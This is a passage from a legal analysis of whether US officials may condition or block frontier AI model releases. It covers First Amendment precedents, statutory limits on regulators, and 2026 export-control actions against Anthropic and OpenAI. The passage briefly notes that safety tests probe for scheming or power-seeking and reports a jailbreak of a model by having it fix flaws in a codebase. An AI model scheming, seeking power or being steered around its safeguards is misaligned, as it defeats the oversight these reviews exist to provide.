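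She stressed that the ruling was narrow. She said that much software is not expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code, the strings of ones and zeros that a computer runs. Judge Nelson dissented, reasoning that most people who want encryption code want to keep messages secret and have no interest in reading the code. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but not that they were invalid for everyone.

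Fletcher's opinion is no longer binding, though lawyers still cite its reasoning. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit agreed on 30 September 1999 to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. Before the rehearing could take place, the government announced further changes to the rules, and in January 2000 it introduced an exemption for publicly available source code. The withdrawal removed an appeals court's holding that a licence for software can trigger the rules on licensing discretion, but it did not affect those rules themselves, which come from the Supreme Court.

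### *Junger v. Daley*

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that export rules covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but might need one for the electronic version.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed a district court that had thought the function of source code outweighed its expressive side. Chief Judge Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. He held that the First Amendment protected the code and that its function mattered only when a court weighed the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rules would reduce them.

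*Junger* is still good law, but it settles less than *Bernstein* did. Martin did not decide whether the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion, or even whether Junger could challenge the scheme on its face. He sent those questions back to the district court because the government had changed the rules while the appeal was pending. A developer can cite *Junger* to show that code may be speech, but needs other authority for the argument about missing standards.

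### Code, weights and outputs

An AI model involves at least three things that might be speech, and the training code is the easiest to classify that way. Engineers write, discuss and publish it, so Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it. But a rule on releasing models does not normally stop anyone from publishing training code, so that protection would do little for a developer whose model was refused approval.

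A developer that publishes its weights has a more direct but weaker claim. Mark and Scher point out that people do not exchange ideas by discussing trillions of individual parameters, and they liken weights to object code. They overstate *Bernstein* by saying the court declined to protect object code, since Fletcher left that question open for lack of evidence. Researchers who study the inside of models do share and analyse weights, so a developer might assemble an evidentiary record like Bernstein's. It would have to show more than that a few specialists learn from the numbers.

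Most of the dispute is about whether the First Amendment protects model outputs. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that it does, because it protects readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld an American's right to receive Chinese propaganda without first asking the Post Office for it. Barthold expects the government to reply that people may read only what is left after it regulates models at the source. In response, he cites *Smith v. California* (1959), where the Court refused to make a bookseller liable for every book in his shop because he would then stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. He also argues that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails.

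Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) reject the first step, arguing that a model's output is not speech because the model has no intentions, and that users therefore have no right to receive it as speech. Barthold's precedents do not fully answer this objection, because they concern propaganda and books written by people. Mark and Scher suggest avoiding the objection by treating the user as the speaker and the model as a tool, which would protect a speech that a politician drafts with a chatbot. This works less well when the user only asks a question. Salib compares the model's answer to a reply from another person, which would not be the asker's speech either.

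Courts have not settled whether chatbot output is speech. The question arose in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had used the company's chatbots. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), which criticizes the May 2025 decision, quotes Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, as "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* notes that she still let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, and that she was deciding only whether the case could continue. According to Barthold, the parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

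The 2026 rulings addressed the question only indirectly. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, challenged AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. LawAI reports that Judge Bernal refused to suspend the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The case is about what a company must say, so a win for xAI would not show that its model's answers are speech.

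In August 2026 Judge Davila declined to block a California law on addictive social-media feeds. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, he held that the feeds were not the platforms' own speech because they reflected users' interests, and he contrasted them with the moral judgments in the platforms' written guidelines. His reasoning counts against Barthold's argument about editorial choice, but a developer that trains its model to follow a published set of values could argue that the model expresses similar judgments and is therefore protected.

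Courts may give different answers for different uses of a model. FIRE, a free-speech group, wants strong protection for AI, but its *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* accepts that a model acting as an agent may not raise the same issues as one giving information. The Second Circuit made a similar distinction in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), when it upheld a registration requirement for sellers of a program that told customers when to trade currency futures. Customers were supposed to obey the program mechanically, so its instructions worked more like commands to a machine than like advice. An approval law for frontier models would cover both kinds of use, because developers release a single model that can write essays and operate a computer.

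### Mark and Scher's forecast

Mark and Scher call model licensing a textbook administrative prior restraint, which restricts speech through a permit system instead of an outright ban. They think it could still survive a free-speech challenge because safety tests look for dangerous conduct, such as scheming or seeking power, and are not meant to suppress opinions. If a court agreed that the tests were content-neutral, the government would only have to show that the rule was substantially related to an important interest.

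They concede that some tests would not be content-neutral. A test for whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon has to examine the content of the model's answers. The government would then have to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard it seldom meets. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent.

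This forecast does not cover the sample clause, because Mark and Scher assume that an approval law will contain clear standards for release. They list such standards first among the safeguards an administrative prior restraint needs. They also suggest that a content-neutral scheme needs none of these safeguards. That goes further than *Thomas*, where the Court dropped *Freedman*'s procedures but still required adequate standards. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) presents the same analysis as "a starting point for future work".

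Barthold is far less accepting of government control over what models may say, and thinks most current proposals to regulate AI outputs would fail. The two sides disagree less about an approval power with no criteria. An official who can block any model for any reason could punish a company whose chatbot gives unwelcome answers about the President. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, makes a similar point as a matter of policy, arguing that the risk of retaliation is particularly high for a product that can create expressive content.

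### What would happen to the sample clause

If releasing a model is protected speech, the clause is almost certainly invalid. It would fail even under the lighter rule in *Thomas* because it has no standards. It also has no deadline, and the APA's duty to decide licence applications within a reasonable time resembles the wording that Fletcher found inadequate in *Bernstein*. The developer could sue before applying and would not have to prove a bad motive or argue about insurance. The Director could hardly answer that the refusal was committed to agency discretion, because he or she would be conceding that the courts could not review it.

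To allow a challenge to the clause on its face, a judge would still have to find that it was aimed closely enough at expression. The government would say that the clause regulates a powerful machine, as Nelson said of encryption. But unlike a building-permit law, which affects a newspaper only when the paper wants to build, the clause would apply to every new frontier model. The same few companies would need the Director's consent repeatedly, so they would have an obvious reason to avoid offending the Director.

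Congress could fix the problem of open-ended discretion by writing criteria, but the most precise criteria may create another. A rule that a model must refuse to give instructions for making nerve agents is narrow and definite, but it singles out speech by its content. A rule on how securely a developer stores its weights avoids that problem but does not help the Director assess what the model can do. Lawmakers would probably need some content-based criteria, and would have to defend them with evidence about the particular danger.

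Salib himself thinks that outputs are not protected speech but that the First Amendment applies, less strictly, to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. The government can regulate loudspeakers fairly freely, but in *Saia v. New York* (1948), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let a police chief decide who could use one, because it gave him no standards. Newspaper boxes are also tools, and the majority in *Lakewood* reasoned that even if a city could ban a particular manner of speaking, it could not leave permission to an official's whim. The developer might therefore defeat the clause without showing that a chatbot's outputs are protected speech.

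If a court decides that the First Amendment does not cover models, the developer loses these arguments and must rely on administrative law and the nondelegation doctrine. A phrase such as "national security" would then be much more likely to be enough as a standard. The Constitution would still protect the company's own speech. A Director who refused approval because the chief executive had criticized the government would be punishing the executive's speech, a kind of retaliation that Anthropic has alleged in its dispute with the Pentagon. But without review criteria, the Director could give almost any other reason, and the developer would have to prove that it was false.

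## May a regulator add requirements that its statute does not contain?

Like the Director in the sample case, earlier officials have refused permission on grounds that Congress never mentioned. Whether courts upheld those refusals has depended largely on how much Congress wrote about approval and how long officials had been using the ground.

### One listed test: *Ethyl v. EPA*

Ethyl Corporation made MMT, a manganese compound that stops car engines from knocking. The Clean Air Act bans new fuel additives that differ substantially from existing ones. The head of the EPA "may waive" the ban if the manufacturer shows that its additive will not cause cars to fail emission standards. If the EPA does not decide within 180 days, the waiver takes effect automatically.

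Ethyl first applied for a waiver for MMT in 1978. The EPA refused three times over emissions, most recently in 1992. In November 1993 it accepted that MMT passed the emissions test, but the following July, the EPA (1994) still refused the waiver, citing "unresolved concerns" about what manganese in exhaust fumes might do to public health. The Administrator said that once a manufacturer had passed the emissions test, she could then consider whether a waiver was in the public interest.

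In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1995), Chief Judge Edwards of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the second stage. Congress had set one specific test, which concerned emissions. The EPA argued that the word "may" gave it a wider choice. Edwards read it as allowing the Administrator to judge the data and decide whether to act or let the 180 days run out, but not to add criteria.

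A neighbouring section counted heavily against the EPA. Congress had addressed health there with a separate test, which let the agency ban an additive whose emissions "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger the public health". The EPA had previously read that test as requiring a significant risk of harm. The Administrator refused Ethyl on only a "reasonable basis for concern", which would have let her keep MMT off the market without meeting the stricter test.

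The EPA also pointed out that the whole Act exists to protect public health. Edwards answered that an agency cannot use a broad statement of purpose to escape the specific scheme Congress wrote. He added that Congress's silence about health did not leave a gap for the EPA to fill. If agencies had every power that Congress had not expressly withheld, he wrote, they would enjoy "virtually limitless hegemony". The EPA's record did not support its position either, since it had handled 23 earlier applications without refusing any on health grounds, and its published guidelines for applicants did not mention health.

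The court ordered the EPA to grant the waiver, whereas the organizers of the Hartsville bank could hope only for a new decision from the Comptroller. The EPA had already found that Ethyl met the sole criterion, so it had nothing left to decide. It could still start proceedings under the health section, but there the agency would have to show the danger.

Even this victory did not get MMT onto the market. Less than a year later, the D.C. Circuit again reviewed the EPA's efforts to block MMT. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Browner* (October 1995), it ordered the agency to treat MMT as registered, a separate legal step, from the date in 1993 when the additive had passed the emissions test. The automatic waiver had not helped Ethyl either, because the D.C. Circuit had held in 1993 that a refusal based on wrong information still counts as a refusal, not a failure to act. A deemed-approval clause would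 likewise protect an AI developer against delay but not against a bad decision.

### The FDA's Pediatric Rule

Doctors often give children medicines tested only on adults, so they have to guess the dose. In 1997 Congress offered drug makers six extra months of market exclusivity if they ran studies on children at the FDA's request. The FDA doubted that this would be enough, so in 1998 it issued the Pediatric Rule, which required companies to test most new drugs on children unless they qualified for a waiver. The rule also let the FDA require a company to develop a children's version of a drug, such as one in a different dosage form.

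The FDA relied on a clause that lets it write regulations "for the efficient enforcement" of the drug statute. Many agencies have a general rulemaking clause like this. Judge Kennedy of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. U.S. Food and Drug Admin* (2002) that the clause only let the FDA carry out powers it had under other sections, not make whatever rules would improve public health.

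The FDA therefore had to find another section that supported the rule. Companies must show that a drug is safe for the uses "suggested" in its labelling, and the agency argued that a label suggests use in children if doctors commonly prescribe the drug to them, even when the label disclaims that use. Kennedy rejected this argument, quoting a 1992 speech in which FDA Commissioner David Kessler told paediatricians that if a company applied only for adult use, "we're stuck". Kennedy also noted that the FDA "shall" approve a drug that meets the statute's conditions, whereas the rule let the agency withhold approval for lack of a study Congress had not required.

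Congress had also chosen a different solution. It had just renewed a system that offered companies incentives to run the studies but let them decline, and Kennedy thought a rule requiring the studies was incompatible with that system. He acknowledged that the FDA's policy might be better than Congress's, but barred the agency from enforcing the rule.

KFF Health News' *Bush Administration Says It Will Support Legislation to Enforce Pediatric Testing Rule* reported that the government would seek to enforce the rule through legislation. U.S. Congress (2003) passed the *Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003* less than fourteen months after the ruling. The Act requires companies to submit studies on children with their applications, and specifies when the FDA must waive a study or may postpone it. In its own rule, the FDA had claimed the power to withdraw a drug's approval over a missing study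 in rare cases, but the Act forbids this. Under another clause, the Act gives the FDA no authority to require assessments other than those the Act describes.

### A listed factor with no pass mark

Congress can also require a regulator to consider a subject without setting a standard for it. Four people who controlled a bank in Lincolnwood, Illinois, wanted to transfer their shares to a new company, mainly to save tax. Any company needs the Federal Reserve Board's approval to take control of a bank. The Board must refuse deals that would create a monopoly, and "in every case" it must consider the financial and managerial resources of the companies and banks involved.

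The Board refused because the new company would have taken on $3.7 million of debt and the bank's capital would have stayed below the Board's minimum ratios. Congress had written neither those ratios nor the Board's general test that a holding company should be "a source of financial and managerial strength" to its bank. An appeals court held that the Board could refuse only if the deal itself would cause or worsen a weakness, and this deal only rearranged the bank's ownership.

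In *Board of Governors of FRS v. First Lincolnwood* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, with Justice Marshall writing for a majority of seven. He relied on Congress's words "every case" and on the Board's long practice, which Congress knew about and had left alone while amending the statute four times. He also pointed out that, on the appeals court's view, the Board would have to approve a company with corrupt managers as long as the deal made them no more corrupt.

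The Board had more support in its statute than the EPA did. Congress had told the Board to consider applicants' finances, and the Board added only the minimum standard they had to meet. An AI law that listed "cybersecurity" as a factor would probably give the Director similar freedom to decide how much security was enough.

### Passports and an open-ended power

The passport statute is closer to the sample clause because it has no list of criteria. It provides that the Secretary of State "may grant and issue passports" under the President's rules. For most of American history people could travel abroad without a passport. In 1952 Congress made it unlawful to leave or enter the country without one if the President issued a proclamation, and he later issued one.

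The State Department refused the artist Rockwell Kent a passport because it considered him a Communist, and it would not look at his application again until he swore an affidavit about whether he had ever been one. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had not given the Secretary of State power to refuse a passport on those grounds.

Justice Douglas agreed that courts and Attorneys General had always called the power discretionary, but he looked at how Secretaries had used it. By 1926, when Congress re-enacted the statute, Secretaries had mostly refused passports because of doubts about an applicant's citizenship or allegiance, or because of illegal conduct. Freedom to travel is part of the liberty that the Constitution protects, so he would not assume that Congress had given the Secretary "unbridled discretion" to refuse for any other reason. This let him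 avoid deciding whether Congress could have done so.

Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, had less success. In 1974 he announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers abroad, and he named hundreds of people. The Secretary revoked his passport in 1979 under a regulation covering people whose activities were likely to cause "serious damage" to national security or foreign policy. The statute mentioned neither revocation nor that ground. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the revocation by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Burger called it "beyond dispute" that the Secretary could refuse passports for reasons the statute did not specify.

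Agee objected that the government had hardly ever used this ground. Burger replied that few people had behaved as Agee had. He reasoned that the government had openly claimed the power since the nineteenth century, that Congress knew of the claim, and that Congress's silence on matters of national security did not mean disapproval. He distinguished *Kent* because the government had treated Communists inconsistently, and because it had punished Kent for his beliefs but Agee for what he did.

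### Does silence leave more room than a list?

An official can have more freedom to add requirements under a statute that lists no criteria than under one that lists a single criterion. When Congress has listed one, the official usually cannot add a second, because the list is evidence that Congress considered the grounds for refusal and stopped where it did. Without a list there is no such evidence, so the official can look for grounds in the statute's purpose and in past practice.

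How much freedom the official gets is less certain. In *Kent*, the lack of criteria counted against the government once a personal liberty was involved. In *Agee*, the government relied on more than a century of its own statements, which a new AI regulator could not do. The Director could start building a record by publishing the insurance requirement early and applying it to everyone, but a court could not say that Congress had accepted the practice until Congress had had time to learn of it.

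A statute's silence about revocation raises the same problem. Agee conceded that if the Secretary could refuse a passport on some ground, he could revoke one on the same ground. But as Edwards recalled in *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit had held in *American Methyl* (1984) that the EPA could not revoke a fuel-additive waiver under a section that did not mention revocation, because Congress had provided another way to remove a harmful additive. The sample statute provides no other way to stop the use of a model that turns out to be dangerous, so a court might be more willing to let the Director withdraw approval.

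### Less deference after 2024

In *First Lincolnwood* and *Agee*, the courts gave weight to the officials' reading of their own powers. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 case, judges also had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, until the Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In *Loper Bright*, a fisheries agency had added a requirement that herring boat owners pay for the government-approved observers their boats had to carry, although Congress had expressly provided for such payments only in certain other fisheries.

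The Court did not decide whether the boat owners had to pay. Judges may still give weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted early and kept, and they must respect discretion that Congress granted. If the sample clause let the Director impose "appropriate" conditions, a court would probably read the word as granting limited discretion. Because the clause has no such word, a court would be unlikely to find that it grants the same discretion. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists the end of *Chevron* among the legal obstacles to updating regulatory definitions quickly.

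The sample statute also has no general rulemaking clause, so the Director could publish an interpretation of the law but probably could not issue a binding regulation that required insurance. For the same reason, the Director would have difficulty fixing the free-speech problem by writing a strict safety test into a regulation.

Mark and Scher conclude that agencies could not set up an approval system for AI models without new legislation, partly because the major questions doctrine requires clear statutory wording. The sample clause meets that objection because Congress plainly required approval. The doctrine would matter if the Director used the clause for something much larger, such as deciding how many frontier models the country should have.

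### The 2026 tariff ruling

The Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. The government had relied on an emergency-powers law that lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of goods. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that those two words "cannot bear such weight" (SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026). He noted that the law does not mention tariffs or duties, and that no earlier President had read it as allowing them. The vote was 6-3, with Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissenting (National Agricultural Law Center, *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*).

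The ruling is narrower than it may sound. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine, so a majority agreed only on the ordinary meaning of the statute. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* that the Court distinguished a power to regulate imports from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. A developer could cite the case against a Director who charged for approval or demanded payments into a government compensation fund. The case is less relevant to a requirement to buy insurance from a private company.

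A challenger's choice of court can also matter. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that suits over these tariffs belonged in the Court of International Trade. Learning Resources had sued in an ordinary federal court, so the Supreme Court ordered its case dismissed, even though it ruled against the tariffs in a companion case.

### Rules, conditions, guidance and promises

How easily a developer could challenge the insurance requirement in court would depend on the form the Director gave it. A binding rule is the easiest to challenge. Developers can often sue before breaking one, because complying costs money.

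Other people may have more trouble bringing a challenge. No drug maker challenged the Pediatric Rule. The plaintiffs were a doctors' association, a free-market think tank and a consumer group, and the FDA repeatedly noted that the companies had not objected. Judge Kennedy replied that the case was about the agency's authority. Similar groups might not get that far now. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that doctors opposed to abortion could not challenge the FDA's relaxed rules on the drug mifepristone, because they had not shown that the rules injured them. An AI safety group whose only complaint was that the Director's conditions were too weak would face the same objection.

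The Director could instead approve one model on condition that its developer buys insurance. The developer can challenge that condition, since the APA treats conditioning a licence as part of licensing. But if the Director would not have approved the model without the condition, a court that found the condition unlawful might send the whole decision, including the approval, back to the Director. A competitor can sometimes sue over an approval that harms its business, as the Florida bank did when the Comptroller chartered its rival.

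Guidance is harder to challenge in court because it has no legal force. In a footnote to the Pediatric Rule decision, Kennedy wrote that courts will not normally review an agency's interpretation by itself unless the plaintiff can show actual harm. A developer would usually have to apply, be refused for not meeting the guidance, and then challenge the refusal. The Director would then have to show that the statute supports the requirement, because an agency cannot expand its powers by publishing its own view of them. The developer could also cite guidance against the Director, as happened to the EPA with its waiver guidelines.

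Voluntary undertakings, the promises an applicant makes to obtain approval, are the least likely to reach a court, but they can change what companies do on a large scale. Marshall noted in *First Lincolnwood* that between 1970 and 1975 the Federal Reserve Board persuaded 397 applicants to add $788 million in capital. BIO, a trade association, observed in *Court Decision Invalidating FDA's Pediatric Rule* that FDA reviewers usually suggested extra studies "informally". Ethyl withdrew its application in 1990, near the end of the 180 days, because the EPA encouraged it to, and later agreed to more time. Each time it gave up the chance of an automatic waiver.

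A company that wins approval by making a promise has little reason to sue, and outsiders may never learn of the promise. The legal question comes up only if the company breaks it. The Board could bargain over capital because it could lawfully refuse an applicant that had too little. If the Director may not refuse a model for lack of insurance, a promise to insure should not give the Director that power, for the reason Davis gave about radio stations that agreed to share their hours. Zenith escaped conviction for ignoring a licence term that Congress had not authorized. But a developer with another model to submit next year would have a strong reason to keep even an unenforceable promise.

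### The demand for insurance

Insurance is a new subject, so the Director's demand resembles the EPA's concern about health more than the Board's capital ratios. *Ethyl* does not settle the case, because the sample clause has no list from which Congress left insurance out. The Director would have to connect insurance to the statute's purpose. The best argument would be that insurers inspect the companies they cover and charge careless ones more, so an insured developer is less likely to cause harm.

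The developer would answer that when Congress wants licence holders to carry insurance, it says so. It wrote financial-protection requirements into the statutes on nuclear reactors and commercial rocket launches. The Director also has no established practice to rely on, and after *Loper Bright* a court would not have to defer to the Director's reading of the statute. *Kent* supports reading open-ended powers narrowly when they cover things people used to do freely, but that case involved a constitutional right to travel, which gets much stronger protection than a company's interest in selling a product.

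The developer should probably win unless the statute shows that the legislature had some concern with compensating victims. For example, the Director's case would be stronger if the definition of "covered model" referred to models capable of causing a certain amount of financial damage.

The developer might still get a weaker remedy than Ethyl did. The EPA had to grant Ethyl's waiver because Ethyl had met the statute's only criterion. The developer has passed every test the government has, but the statute does not say that passing them is enough, so the Director could argue that other questions remain open. A court would probably order a new decision rather than approval, unless the Director had already conceded that insurance was the only obstacle. An applicant can therefore get a stronger remedy under a statute that names a demanding test than under one that names none.

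### Safety tests, security measures and content rules

Safety tests are the easiest requirement to defend. An official deciding whether to approve a model needs to know what it can do, and Congress is unlikely to have expected approvals without evidence. The Pediatric Rule decision depended on wording that limited the FDA to the uses a label suggests, and the sample clause has no such limit. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of intended uses, so its developer could not easily object that a test covered a use the developer had never claimed.

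The power to ask for evidence has limits. The State Department turned Kent down partly because he would not answer a question, and the Court held that the Secretary could not refuse him for that when the answer would not have been a lawful ground for refusal. The Director could therefore ask for test results on cyberattacks if a dangerous result would justify refusal, but could not ask for a list of political donations by the developer's staff. Requiring a developer to build a different product, as the FDA did with children's versions of drugs, would also need firmer support than requiring it to test its existing product.

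Security measures, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, are more debatable. Thieves could steal the weights whether or not the developer released the model, so a developer could argue that the release does not create the risk. The appeals court in *First Lincolnwood* accepted that kind of argument. The Supreme Court rejected it, but Marshall could rely on the statute's words "in every case" and on a listed factor. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the Board was using one transaction to take over the daily supervision of banks, which Congress had given to someone else. A Director who prescribed a developer's entire security programme would invite the same complaint. A requirement tied to the release, such as protection against outsiders extracting the weights through the public service, would be legally safer.

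Content rules would be the hardest to justify. If Congress defined covered models by their ability to help someone make weapons, the Director could reasonably refuse a model that gave usable instructions for a nerve agent, subject to the First Amendment. The statute's purpose would support that refusal, and the danger would be closer to Agee's conduct than to Kent's beliefs. The statute's purpose would not support a demand that a model be politically balanced. Such a demand would affect what millions of people read, so a court could invoke the major questions doctrine. It would also raise the kind of constitutional doubt that led Douglas to read the passport statute narrowly. A Director who still wanted political balance would probably seek it as a voluntary undertaking, because that form would be the least likely to come before a court.

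## How did the US government control model releases in 2026 without a licensing law?

No US statute in force in 2026 required companies to get approval before releasing a frontier model. In June, the government used an export-control order to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two models, which led the company to withdraw them entirely. The same month, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its newest models, without issuing an order, and OpenAI complied. The government published no release criteria in either case.

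### From Mythos to the August framework

The government had been testing frontier models by agreement since 2024. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that by May 2026 five developers had signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office. The office had completed more than 40 assessments, but developers did not need its approval to release a model.

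In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. It gave the model to selected partners instead of the public, The Information reports. When the company wanted to widen access, the White House refused.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to Tillipman, the White House had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony hours before it began, after phone calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Critics worried that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

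The order published in the Federal Register directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order doesn't limit how long the public may have to wait once partners have access. It also sets no passing score, because the classified threshold determines only which models the framework covers.

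The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing is narrow. It provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes a licensing requirement, and another section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. A developer therefore could not have used it to stop the Commerce Department from acting under a different statute, as the department did ten days later.

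On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and the publicly released Fable 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It described the technique as asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying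 the problem, but the government published no technical findings that could be used to check its account.

Access returned after 19 days. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House, and that Fable came back with tighter guardrails and more requests routed to weaker models.

Meanwhile, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The White House's cybersecurity and science-policy offices had asked for the limited release, according to Quartz (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer.

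In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI says it agreed because it thought this was the best route to a broad release within weeks, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The voluntary framework was not due until August, so officials handled the release without it.

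The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. By then, De Mooy writes, roughly 100 organizations had early access to frontier models, but nobody outside the process knew how officials chose them. Officials had also reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing office to stop publishing its assessments. In September, the administration and company leaders reached an accord. It also depended on the companies' consent, since Congress had still not passed a licensing law.

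### How Commerce can require a licence by letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President, acting mainly through the Commerce Department, require licences for exports of goods, software and technology. Exports include sending an item abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

Companies can export most American software without a licence. However, Commerce Department regulations let the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, require a particular company to get one by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter specifies which products, destinations or users need a licence because of the risk of certain military or other dangerous uses. The Bureau does not have to publish the letter or invite comments first. Nvidia disclosed in 2022 that it had received such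 a letter about selling its most advanced AI chips to China and Russia. An individual who wilfully exports without a required licence can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The June directive also reached Anthropic as a letter, although the company's statement does not name the regulation behind it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. The directive formally restricted only foreigners, but a company that cannot reliably identify foreign users has to withdraw its model or risk breaking the law. Commerce can therefore take a model off the American market without claiming any power over American users.

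Export law's criteria for licences are of little use to an AI developer. Under the Act, officials should restrict exports only as far as necessary to significantly further US foreign policy, or to prevent a significant increase in another country's military potential that would harm US security. They must also consider the effect on the economy. One of the Act's few specific grounds for refusing a licence is that the export would seriously harm the American defence industry. The regulations add policies for particular items and destinations.

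A court would probably find that this gives enough guidance to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. But a developer can't work out from a phrase like "military potential" how well a chatbot has to resist jailbreaks. Anthropic's statement suggests that it had to guess. If Commerce had required the company to block every known jailbreak, or only those that helped hackers more than rival models did, it could have tried to meet that requirement.

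The Act also exempts these decisions from most of the APA, including its provisions on rulemaking, licensing and judicial review. A developer therefore cannot use the APA to argue that a refusal was arbitrary, or to demand reasons for it or a decision within a reasonable time. Commerce can rely on this exemption, whereas the Director in the sample case would have to persuade a court that the approval decision was committed to agency discretion.

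### What could a developer still argue?

The exemption does not clearly exclude constitutional claims, so under *Webster v. Doe* a court could probably hear them. A developer could also argue that Commerce acted beyond its legal authority (ultra vires), since Congress gave it power over exports and not over the release of AI models in general.

That argument is strongest for ordinary customers. A user in France receives Fable's answers, but the model stays on a server. In its advice on cloud computing, Commerce had generally distinguished using software remotely from exporting it. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to extend the Act to remote access, which suggests that some legislators doubted the Act already covered it. The government could reply that certain answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. It would have a better case for restricting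 foreign employees who handle source code or technical details, because the Act expressly covers such releases. A court could therefore uphold the June directive for some of Anthropic's staff but reject it for the public.

Ultra vires claims rarely succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass" and confined them to cases where an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition. A developer might have a better chance under the First Amendment, where it could cite the encryption cases to challenge a licence without usable standards. It could also allege retaliation if officials had recently attacked the company for its views.

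A due-process claim would focus on how Commerce acted. Anthropic had no chance to answer the specific evidence before the directive took effect, and it complained in its statement that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The government would argue that a warning would have given hackers time to exploit the flaw. That would be a reasonable excuse for a very short suspension, but a weaker one for withholding the evidence for weeks.

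OpenAI received a request, not an order, so it would first have needed to show that the request was a disguised threat. In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked them in advance for their cooperation and told them that the police had the lists too. It had no power to ban books, but the Supreme Court still held that it was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

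OpenAI could have pointed out that its request came within two weeks of the directive to Anthropic. But OpenAI described its situation as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), which would have undermined the claim. A judge would also have had to decide whether releasing a model is speech.

No one appears to have sued over the June directive or the request to OpenAI. Anthropic complied, called the directive a misunderstanding and had its models back in less than three weeks. OpenAI waited about two weeks. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer and antagonized the officials deciding when the models could return.

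### How judges treated the Pentagon's security judgment

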